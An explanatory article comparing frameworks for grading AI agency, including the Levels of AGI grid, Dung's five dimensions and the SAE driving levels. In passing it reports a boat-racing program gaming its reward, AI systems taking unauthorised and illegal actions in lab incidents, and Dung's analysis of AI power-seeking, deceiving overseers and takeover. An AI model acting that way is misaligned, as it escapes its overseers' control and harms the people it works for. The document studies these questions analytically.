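# Rival sets of dimensions for scoring how agentic AI systems are

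## What it means to score how agentic an AI system is

An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that takes actions toward a goal on someone's behalf without needing direction at every step. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, whereas Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Since 2023, several groups have instead asked how agentic a given system is. They answer using several dimensions, which are properties a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as how far it works without supervision or how far ahead it plans. Agenticness, in this usage, is the degree to which a system has the properties people associate with an agent, and a scheme is a published set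 of dimensions for describing agenticness.

The idea that agency comes in degrees is older than language models. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency (autonomy, social ability, responsiveness to the environment and initiative) from a stronger one with human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation (recounted in Bent, 2025, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*).

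### Why a yes-or-no label says too little

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks through the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and then searches the internet for related work and compiles the document itself. This saves the user time but takes away control because, as Chan and colleagues note, the user would neither need to specify which papers are relevant nor be able to.

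The words "tool" and "agent" describe these two systems well enough, but systems in between are harder to classify. One might find and rank the papers but wait for the user to pick. Another might write the whole review but ask for approval of its reading list first. A third might need no approval but work only in cardiology. A binary label has to call each of them either a tool or an agent, but in the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues see no clear line between "agents" and systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time.

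The label "agent" also obscures differences among the systems it covers. Bent describes two papers from one AI conference, both with "agents" in their titles. In one, the agents are language models connected in a hierarchical framework to make medical decisions. In the other, the agents learn to play games such as hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). Readers can infer almost nothing about the second kind of agent from a finding about the first, and a test built for one may not fit the other.

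Thresholds are still useful, because laws and benchmarks need a defined scope. Bent keeps a yes-or-no test, a set of minimum requirements, and grades only the systems that pass it. The dimensions make it possible to specify where a threshold lies and how far beyond it a system goes. They don't measure a system's inner life. Chan and colleagues and Shavit and colleagues both state that agency in their sense is separate from consciousness.

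### Dimensions, levels and a rule for placing systems

A complete scheme has dimensions, levels on each dimension, and a rule for assigning a system to a level. The autonomy scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has all three. It runs from A.0 to A.5, and a short description of each level serves as the rule. At A.2, the principal (the person or group the system acts for) must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the system does most tasks alone but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. The literature-review system that asks for approval of its reading list would probably go at A.3 if the assessor considers the list critical, a judgement that verbal rules leave open.

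The schemes from Chan and colleagues and from Shavit and colleagues are less complete, because they name dimensions but give no levels. Shavit and colleagues explain each dimension with a comparison. For example, a system that plays any board game expertly handles more complex environments than one that plays only chess. Such a comparison ranks two systems against each other but doesn't place either on a scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. By contrast, it ties most of its performance levels to percentiles of skilled adults, which someone could in principle test a system against.

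Levels such as A.0 to A.5 form an ordinal scale, which ranks the levels but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The step from A.1 to A.2 may be larger or smaller than the step from A.4 to A.5, just as the gap between first and second place in a race may differ from the gap between fourth and fifth.

A toy scheme shows what follows from this. It has two dimensions, independence (how long a system works before a person has to step in) and breadth (how many kinds of task it handles), each with levels from 0 to 3. Three imaginary systems have these profiles, a profile being a system's levels on all dimensions, kept separate and not added up:

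| System | Independence | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 3 |

Profile *a* dominates profile *b* if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one (*aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every dimension *i*, and *aⱼ* > *bⱼ* for some dimension *j*). Y dominates X because it has the same breadth and more independence. Z also dominates X. Neither Y nor Z dominates the other, because Y is more independent and Z is broader, so the scheme does not determine which is more agentic.

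Adding up the levels, which gives Y a total of 4 and Z a total of 5, is not justified because it treats every step on every dimension as the same size, and an ordinal scale holds no information about the size of steps. If the top level of independence were relabelled as 6 instead of 3, the levels would keep their order and the scale would mean the same thing, but Y would total 7, more than Z. Whether one system dominates another does not change under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order.

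Pairs like Y and Z become more common as a scheme gains dimensions. If two systems never tied, and either was equally likely to be ahead on each dimension independently of the rest, one would dominate the other with probability 1/2^(*d*−1), where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is a half for two dimensions, an eighth for four and a sixteenth for five. Real dimensions are not independent. Bent, for example, expects a system that keeps better track of its own state over time to handle its environment better as well, so dominance should be more common than these figures suggest. Still, each added dimension gives more detail but leaves fewer pairs that can be ranked. Chan and colleagues write that a system has more agency the more of their characteristics it has, but this ranks two systems only when one dominates the other. To rank the remaining pairs, an assessor has to decide how much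 breadth a step of independence is worth. A regulator worried about unsupervised action and a company choosing a versatile assistant would have good reason to decide differently.

### What receives the score

An assessor may be scoring a model, a system that combines the model with tools, or one deployment of that system for a particular user, and a product's name does not always make clear which. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that illustrates all three. OpenAI develops the model, GPT-4, and connects it to tools, such as an environment for running code. An outside developer then builds an app on top, with a user interface, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and an email template for sending invitations. Finally, a customer opens a session and sets the scheduling requirements. GPT-4 alone can write an invitation, but the assistant can also send it.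 If the customer insists on approving every message, the deployment is less independent than the assistant could be, even though the model is the same.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore expect one underlying model's profile to vary hugely with its tools and environment. Their examples specify the setup in brackets, such as ChatGPT-3.5 ("stand-alone chat completion") and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("with tool use"). A score for "Claude" or "ChatGPT" without such a note is hard to interpret.

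The choice of unit rests on the distinction between capability, which is what a system could do, and deployment, which is what its tools, permissions and users let it do in a given use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The two could be equally good at picking trades, but they differ in permission, which determines how much damage a bad pick does before anyone notices.

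The schemes treat this distinction differently. Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality (the breadth of tasks that a system does well) by potential because, they argue, requiring deployment would bring in legal and social hurdles unrelated to the technology. They concede that a system's potential and its performance in practice can differ. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert", the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but think it may be only "Competent", the 50th, in ordinary use, since most people cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. They handle autonomy separately. Greater capability makes more autonomous ways of using a system possible, and designers and users choose among them.

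*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, independent of its capability. This holds for reducing autonomy, since a developer can always make a capable system ask permission more often. A developer can just as easily remove the supervision from a weak system, but the system would then fail unsupervised, and its level would not rise on a scale that counts only *reliable* independent work. According to the paper, current evaluations of agents rely mainly on capability benchmarks. A high benchmark score therefore does not determine a system's position on any dimension that depends on deployment.

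### The pattern from driving

Several of the schemes took their idea of levels from cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, issued a standard on driving automation in 2014, and the current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sets out six levels, which ANSI's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* explains along these lines:

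| Level | Name | What the automation does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | No sustained part of the driving | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches for hazards, responds to them and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Stands ready to take over on request |
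| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Need not respond to a request to take over |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving, without set conditions | Need not respond to a request to take over |

The important break comes between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) explains that the human still does part of the driving at Level 2, while the system does all of it at Level 3. Moving from Level 3 to 4 changes only who responds when something goes wrong, and moving from Level 4 to 5 removes only the limits on where and when the system can drive. Because the single scale combines several kinds of difference, it makes no sense to call Level 4 twice as automated as Level 2.

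The standard also assigns a level to the feature that is engaged, not to the vehicle. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the technically equivalent text that SAE published jointly with the standards body ISO, gives as examples a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on freeways and a Level 4 feature for a bounded city centre. If one car had both, its level would depend on which was switched on. The levels also depend on the roles people are designed to have, regardless of what they actually do. If a driver stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control, they still have the role of driver, and the level stays at 1. The same problem arises when a user approves an AI system's every request without reading it, because the design includes supervision that the user doesn't provide in practice.

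Morris and colleagues cite the SAE levels as a precedent for grading progress toward AGI, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt them into A.0 to A.5. The levels fit AI imperfectly because driving is one task with known parts, so "all the driving" has a definite meaning, while "all tasks" for a general-purpose AI system does not. The AI schemes that borrowed the levels named the scale "autonomy", although the SAE standard advises against the word "autonomous", which, ANSI reports, people use inconsistently and confusingly about vehicles. SAE called its levels descriptive rather than normative, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise warn that the top of their autonomy scale is generally not a desirable goal.

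### The published schemes

The table below gives the stated purposes and dimensions of six proposals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme appeared in *Nature* in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, with the same four dimensions. Three more proposals are related: Anthony Aguirre's triad of autonomy, generality and intelligence; Leonard Dung's revision of the list by Chan and colleagues; and Wissuchek and Zschech's scheme, which merges earlier ones.

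| Authors | Date | Stated purpose | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 2023 | Anticipate harms from increasingly agentic systems | Underspecification; directness of impact; goal-directedness; long-term planning |
| Morris and colleagues | 2023 | Compare models, assess risks and measure progress toward AGI | Performance; generality; autonomy |
| Shavit and colleagues | 2023 | Propose practices for keeping agentic systems safe and accountable | Goal complexity; environmental complexity; adaptability; independent execution |
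| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 2025 | Support the governance of AI agents | Autonomy; efficacy; goal complexity; generality |
| Bent | 2025 | Give research, evaluation and policy a precise vocabulary | Environmental interaction; goal-directed behaviour; temporal coherence; learning and adaptation; autonomy |
| Lassiter and Bent | 2026 | Organise the methods for evaluating agents | The same five as Bent |

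## Four characteristics tied to harm: Chan and colleagues, and Dung's revision

Chan and 21 colleagues presented their scheme in 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Researchers in that field had mostly studied the harms of systems already in use, such as hiring software and recommendation feeds, but Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harms. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view, found in earlier work on accountability, that a system's designers control what it does. In machine learning, they argue, designers supply an objective and a training method but don't spell out the behaviour. They expect increasingly agentic systems to cause slow, society-wide damage, take decisions out of people's collective control, concentrate power among those who build them, and do harm in ways nobody has yet identified.

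### The four definitions

Each characteristic is a matter of degree:

| Characteristic | The degree to which ... |
|---|---|
| Underspecification | the system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers give it, without concrete instructions on how |
| Directness of impact | its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening |
| Goal-directedness | it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective |
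| Long-term planning | its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, to make predictions over a long horizon, or both |

"Underspecification" measures what a system can do with vague instructions, rather than a fault in the instructions themselves. A system that fails whenever its instructions are vague scores low.

The words "as if" in the third definition mean that an assessor can judge goal-directedness from behaviour. A system can also be highly goal-directed toward an objective its makers did not intend. Chan and colleagues give the example of a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which left the course and drove in circles for ever because that earned more points than finishing the race.

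The fourth definition, of long-term planning, is the loosest because long-range prediction is enough to satisfy it. A climate model that forecasts the year 2100 counts as having some long-term planning, even though it does not choose any actions.

### The literature review, change by change

Chan and colleagues illustrate increasing agency with the literature review described earlier. A person can compile the review using a search engine or delegate it to a system that needs only the topic. They say that WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, could do part of the delegated work. They don't say which characteristic each change raises, but readers can mostly infer this from their definitions.

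Giving the system only a topic instead of typed queries increases underspecification, because the system has to work out what to search for, which papers matter and how to arrange them. It also increases long-term planning, because the decisions depend on one another. For example, the first paper the system reads affects which bibliography it follows, and so what ends up in the review.

Directness of impact is harder to judge. The system now adds search results to the document without a person intervening, but the document still goes to a person before anything else happens. Directness has risen if "the world" includes the document, but has hardly changed if it means something beyond the user's screen. If the system published the finished review on a website by itself, directness would rise on either reading, and the other three characteristics would not change.

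Goal-directedness may not rise. A search engine ranks pages by a numerical measure of relevance, so it acts very much as if it were built for a quantifiable objective. The quality of a literature review is harder to quantify. The second system is therefore clearly ahead on two characteristics, arguably ahead on a third, and perhaps level or behind on the last. If it is behind, neither system dominates the other, so the definitions alone don't rank them, even though most people would agree with Chan and colleagues about which is more agentic.

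### No levels and no formula

The scheme has no levels and no rule for combining the four characteristics. Chan and colleagues say only that more of them means more agency, "particularly in combination". The phrase suggests that the characteristics reinforce one another, which would affect how systems compare. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on one characteristic and 0.1 on another, while system B scores 0.5 on both. Adding the scores gives each system 1.0. Multiplying them gives A 0.09 and B 0.25, because a high score counts for little when the other is low. "Particularly in combination" fits multiplication better than addition, but the paper doesn't rule out either.

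This was enough to call attention to a class of systems, and the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, later drew on the four characteristics. It is not enough for Chan and colleagues' own suggestion that society might agree on a threshold of agency above which a system could not operate in sectors such as energy, finance, health care and the military. To apply the threshold, a regulator would first have to decide whether A or B is closer to it. Chan and colleagues leave the necessary metrics to future work.

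### Where the characteristics come from

Three of the four characteristics come from principal-agent theory, a branch of economics about what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), as when a landlord hires a property manager. The manager signs leases and orders repairs directly, which corresponds to directness of impact. The arrangement runs for years, so the manager has to plan. The landlord doesn't explain how to choose each tenant, which is underspecification. The manager also knows more about the flats than the landlord does and may want something different, such as a quick letting fee instead of a reliable tenant. Chan and colleagues put humans in the landlord's place and algorithmic systems in the manager's, and hold that it makes sense to speak of an algorithm's incentives.

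Goal-directedness comes from AI research. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines a rational agent as one that selects the actions it expects to maximise a performance measure, and in reinforcement learning the agent seeks to maximise a numerical reward. It makes sense that this characteristic didn't come from economics, because economists can take for granted that a hired manager has aims, whereas software systems vary in how goal-directed they are.

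### Autonomy and the factory robot

Most later schemes include autonomy, but Chan and colleagues leave it out because they think the word combines things they want to keep separate. In their terms, it corresponds most closely to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other three characteristics. They cite a robotics definition of autonomy as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, and point out that many factory robots have this ability. These robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues say they are autonomous but lack agency.

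A factory robot may not score low on all four characteristics. An arm that welds car bodies by repeating a programmed path has low underspecification, since an engineer has specified every movement. It also scores low on long-term planning, because the welds follow a fixed order and the robot decides nothing. Its goal-directedness depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The arm acts as if someone designed it to place welds within a millimetre of the right spot, which is a quantifiable objective. But if a car body arrives ten centimetres out of position, the arm will repeat the same path and miss the spot, whereas a system pursuing the objective would adjust.

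The robot's directness of impact is high, because the arm joins metal with no human in between, which is all the definition requires. Chan and colleagues discount the robot because it stays in the factory and affects only the product. Those reasons concern how far its effects spread, which is not one of the four characteristics. By their own definitions the robot has a little agency, so their claim that such robots "do not have agency" is too strong.

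They are still right on the wider point that a single score for autonomy would hide the fact that a machine can run unattended for months with no latitude in how it does its job. Comparing two robots would have shown this better than describing one. The second could be an arm that has learned by trial and error to pack boxes of any shape as fast as possible. It would be just as confined as the welding robot and need an operator no more often, but it would score higher on underspecification and goal-directedness, and probably on planning too.

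Chan and colleagues also distinguish agentic systems from ordinary automated decision-making, partly because agentic systems lack low-level instructions. Software that refuses benefit claims by a fixed formula affects claimants directly and sometimes terribly, but someone has specified exactly how it decides. Chan and colleagues accept that the two kinds of system share many harms, so a low score on their characteristics doesn't mean that a system is harmless.

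### Does calling software an agent shift the blame?

"Autonomy" has a moral meaning as well as a technical one. Tollon, discussing earlier work by Johnson and Noorman, separates the engineering sense, in which a system acts without substantive human control, from the moral sense that has traditionally been the basis for human responsibility. "Agent" has a similar double meaning, and Chan and colleagues discuss a resulting objection, that people who call software an agent may blame it for harm instead of the company that built it.

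Chan and colleagues reply that agency in their sense is separate from responsibility. A principal can be responsible for what an agent does, as when an employer is liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm. They want scrutiny to extend beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company cultures that drive the release of systems. They also argue that people who think AI cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own agency to it.

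Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject the starting point of this reply. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, and that it makes no sense to speak of an AI model's agency "increasing" as if it were a quantity inside the model. They add that such talk is convenient for companies that may later want to avoid blame. They cite, among other evidence, a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not.

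Chan and colleagues don't rely on people's impressions, so that study isn't a problem for their scheme. Whether a system sends emails without anyone's approval is a fact about the system and its setup, whatever observers call it. One could therefore accept everything Timaite and Castelle say about the word "agency" and still keep the four characteristics under another name.

Their point about blame is harder to answer. The comparison with negligent hiring shows that a principal can be held responsible, but not that anyone will be. It also fails in one respect, because an employee can be sued too but software cannot, so blame that moves from a company to its software falls on nobody. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, gives some reason to worry. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported security incidents in which their systems took unauthorised and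 in some cases illegal actions, and according to Fourie nobody has attributed those actions to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. Scores on these dimensions don't settle who is liable, and Fourie adds that scoring degrees of agency leaves open which type of agency is involved. A corporation, for example, can be a legal agent, able to make contracts and answer for them in court, whether or not it is a moral one.

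### Dung's five dimensions

In the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, reworks the list into a general account of agency, meant to cover bacteria, cats and people as well as software. It has five dimensions, and for most of them Dung describes a minimal form and a high one:

| Dimension | Minimal form | High form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks out or maintains certain states in many situations, so that ascribing goals to it helps to predict it | Chooses actions by representing how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them |
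| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour without a prompt | Also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and assists | Acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful as steps to others | Produces coherent plans over long periods |
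| Intentionality | Not set out separately | Acts for reasons that it can reflect on and endorse |

Dung takes two dimensions from Chan and colleagues. Directness of impact is renamed efficacy. Planning keeps almost the same wording, but Dung replaces "designed/trained" with "able", which moves the dimension from what the makers intended to what the system can do. This change suits Chan and colleagues' observation that planning-related abilities can emerge in language models trained only to predict text. For example, adding the words "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved such models' sequential reasoning. Under the original wording, an ability that nobody trained for would not clearly count.

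Dung keeps the term "goal-directedness" but redefines it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung holds that a system has goals in the minimal sense if ascribing goals to it is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling its behaviour. A chess program meets this definition because supposing that it wants to capture the queen helps predict its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out, and saying that it "wants" the right answer doesn't improve predictions of its behaviour. The complexity of the goal doesn't affect the score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later filled this gap by making goal complexity a separate dimension.

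Dung drops underspecification from the list and adds autonomy, which Chan and colleagues had rejected. Dung bases the high form of autonomy on a passage in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which says that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues quote the same passage but read it as describing underspecification. Part of underspecification therefore remains in Dung's list as the high form of autonomy.

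Dung gives self-starting and direct effects separate dimensions, which also avoids some of the mixing that Chan and colleagues complained about. But autonomy still combines starting one's own behaviour with learning, and a system can do one without the other. ChatGPT has learned an enormous amount but, as Dung describes it, acts only when someone prompts it. Since the high form of autonomy requires the minimal one, ChatGPT's learning does not raise its score on this dimension.

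### A floor for agency

Dung argues that the other four dimensions presuppose minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moved at random might start its own behaviour and knock things over without help, but its independence would not serve any goal. A system that isn't minimally goal-directed therefore scores zero on every dimension and is not an agent. Among systems that meet this minimum, Dung counts one as more agentic than another if its profile dominates the other's.

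The welding arm fails Dung's minimal test if it repeats its path wherever the car happens to be, because ascribing a goal to it then predicts nothing that its program doesn't already predict. Its direct effect on the metal therefore no longer counts. The box-packing arm passes because it changes its movements to suit each box. Dung's account agrees with Chan and colleagues that the welding arm has no agency, but gives a better reason than its confinement to a factory.

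Dung's account of efficacy is less convincing. Dung gives game-playing AI low efficacy because its environment is only virtual, and reserves high efficacy for action on the physical world. But an AI agent that moves money between bank accounts without supervision has effects as real as a robot's, even though it touches nothing physical. Chan and colleagues handle this case better because they refer to affecting "the world" without specifying the physical world. Dung also accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy and so have diminished agency. This follows from the definition, but some readers will see it as a reason to change the definition, since such a person can get a lot done by asking others.

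### Acting for reasons

Dung adds intentionality, which has no counterpart in the earlier scheme, because many philosophers equate agency with acting for reasons, and leaving it out would depart from established usage. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes the core tenet of the philosophy of action as the view that agents act for reasons, which explain what they do. On the classical version of this view, only humans are genuine agents, although Wong notes that others recognise primitive actions that need no reasons, perhaps even in single-celled organisms. Dung accommodates both views by making intentionality one of five dimensions, so that a bacterium counts as an agent but a person who acts for reasons has more agency.

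The philosopher Butlin had proposed a modest standard for this dimension, which some existing AI meets. Certain reinforcement-learning systems model the consequences of each action and use that model to look ahead. A delivery robot of this kind might represent that the left corridor leads to a charger and that reaching the charger is valuable, and so turn left. According to Butlin, the robot acts for a reason because it acts on a fact that, given its goals, counts in favour of turning left.

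Dung has two objections to Butlin's standard. First, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes is already the high form of goal-directedness, so the standard would count one ability twice. Second, the standard would be too broad, because Dung requires the reasons to belong to the system. The human brain calculates the outcomes of movements in ways that the person can neither notice nor reflect on, and philosophers don't normally regard those calculations as the person's reasons.

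Dung's positive proposal is that two conditions are together sufficient for intentional agency. Dung leaves open whether they are necessary. The first is that the system has beliefs, which need not be just like human ones. They are structured pieces of information that the system can recombine with one another and with different motivations, and that it adjusts when new evidence arrives. The second is that the system can consider its reasons *as* reasons and endorse or revise them. To meet this condition, the delivery robot would have to be able to ask whether a low battery is a good enough reason to delay a parcel. Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of both conditions. Consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, so if agency depended on it, telling which systems are agents would be just as hard.

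The double-counting objection is good, and any scheme meant to have separate dimensions should take it into account. But the demanding standard is hard to test. Dung suggests looking at a system's explicit verbal reasoning, together with methods for tracking its internal representations. A language model will readily produce a thoughtful explanation of its action, but the explanation may have little to do with what caused the action, so the test has to rely mostly on the internal methods.

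It is also unclear what intentionality adds to an assessment of harm. Dung asks how each dimension bears on the risk that an advanced AI seeks power at humanity's expense. Without goals, a system would not seek power systematically. If it needs humans to prompt it or act for it, people who notice something wrong can stop helping, though it might deceive them first or find ways to become more independent. Without long-term planning, it could hardly carry out a takeover. Intentionality is the only dimension whose relevance Dung calls unclear, because a system that can revise its goals might be less predictable or might be less inclined to seek power. The dimension is more clearly useful in debates about moral status, because a being that reflects on its interests and endorses them might matter morally even if it feels nothing. Dung explores this view without adopting it. Chan and colleagues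 were not asking about moral status, so leaving intentionality out did little harm to their analysis.

### Responses to Dung

Later writers have mostly borrowed or altered Dung's account, and they differ most on acting for reasons. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) adopts all five dimensions, but notes that some authors ascribe acting for reasons to AI without assuming that it has beliefs and desires. Lassiter and Bent treat intentionality as a component of goal-directed behaviour. They report a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades intentionality from a system's behaviour, in part by checking whether the system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. An evaluator could run that test today, but a system could pass it without reflecting on a reason. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai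 and Railton (2026) offer a separate list of seven capacities, including learning, planning and autonomy, and reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agents. They count a robotic vacuum cleaner as an agent with a low profile.

Barnaby Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* offers the most substantial alternative. Crook adopts Dung's approach but selects eight dimensions: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's preferences, goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. Crook then scores a video recommendation system that has learned to maximise viewing time. The system scores well on goal-directedness and structural coherence, and fairly well on learning and flexibility. It scores low to moderate on autonomy, because it acts only in response to users, and very poorly on reflexivity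 and embodiment.

Crook argues that the low scores are part of the danger. People recognise agents largely by their bodies, self-started movement and persistence over time, and they become careful around something they recognise as an agent with its own aims, as a runner slows down for a growling dog. The recommender has none of the features that prompt this caution, but it is good at getting what it was trained to get, so people may watch for much longer than they wanted without feeling that anything is working against them.

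If this is right, a higher score on a dimension doesn't always mean more harm, and an assessor can't judge how dangerous a system is by counting its high scores. Chan and colleagues also worry about recommenders that learn to manipulate their users, but they emphasise characteristics in combination, which would lead an assessor to focus on systems that score high on everything. The evidence for Crook's mechanism is still thin. Studies link recommender systems to excessive viewing, but the claim that people would suffer less harm if they recognised the recommender as an agent rests on experiments showing that people respond differently to a system depending on its description. Crook calls that evidence merely suggestive.

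## Autonomy as a way of using AI: Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Dung and Crook treat autonomy as a property of a system, one that ChatGPT largely lacks because it waits for a prompt. Morris and colleagues instead treat it as a way for a person and a system to work together, so the same system can be at different levels in different uses. They wanted to replace the argument over whether AGI has arrived with a scale of progress toward it, not to define agents. After comparing nine earlier definitions of AGI, they based that scale on performance and generality and gave autonomy a separate scale.

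### The performance grid

The grid has five performance levels above "No AI" and two degrees of generality, narrow and general. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
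|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
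| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

The September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but still rates the language models of September 2023. The last column therefore doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would rate.

From Level 2 upward, the framework compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, these are people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, not its best result. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging AGI". AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures better than any scientist,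 is four levels higher on performance but narrow, so neither system outranks the other overall.

Morris and colleagues don't say what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. They leave the benchmark to others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, and that these choices largely determine whether a system qualifies.

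Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a different comparison group. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Most such adults cannot program, so a system could easily beat the sample's median on a programming task and still fall well short of the median programmer, the standard for "Competent". Burnell and colleagues also judge existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. As of March 2026, then, nobody could place a general system on the grid with much confidence.

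### Six ways of working with AI

The autonomy scale also runs from 0 to 5, but its levels describe how a person and a system divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Examples | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: AI as a tool | The human controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Using a search engine; reading a sign with a translation app | Competent Narrow AI |
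| 2: AI as a consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Having a language model summarise documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess-playing AI | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an expert | The AI drives the interaction, and the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI to advance science, as in protein folding | Expert AGI |
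| 5: AI as an agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

These levels depend on who is using a system and how, so a chess program like Stockfish has no single autonomy level. Stockfish plays better than any human, which makes it Superhuman however it is used. But a player who uses it to check one move after a game is using a tool, while a student who spends an evening trying out ideas against it and studying its replies has something closer to a collaborator.

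Some of the examples fit their levels badly. A biologist typically gives AlphaFold a protein sequence, gets a structure back and decides what to do with it. This is consultation under the definitions, because the biologist drives the interaction, but protein folding is the example for Level 4. It seems to be placed there because of the system's capability or the importance of its results. An assessor who wants to keep autonomy separate from capability should follow the definitions rather than the examples.

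### What capability unlocks

Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability "unlocks" autonomy levels but doesn't determine which one people use. They point out that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, a driving examiner will want a candidate to drive without automation, and some enthusiasts will prefer to drive themselves. Similarly, a school might ban AI from an exam no matter how good the AI becomes.

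The last column of the table gives the capability at which Morris and colleagues think people are likely to succeed in deploying and adopting each way of working. For Levels 1 to 4, they also name a lower capability at which success is possible. Collaboration, for example, is possible with Emerging AGI and likely with Competent AGI. A narrow system generally needs a higher performance level than a general one to support the same level of autonomy, because a general system rated Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at the task in hand.

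This separation fits the paper's principle that AGI is defined by a system's potential, not its deployment. Suppose a system could do most cognitive work as well as a skilled adult, but the law required a human to sign off on every action. Under this principle, it would still be AGI. If AGI had to act autonomously in practice, such a law could stop the system from counting as AGI without changing what it can do.

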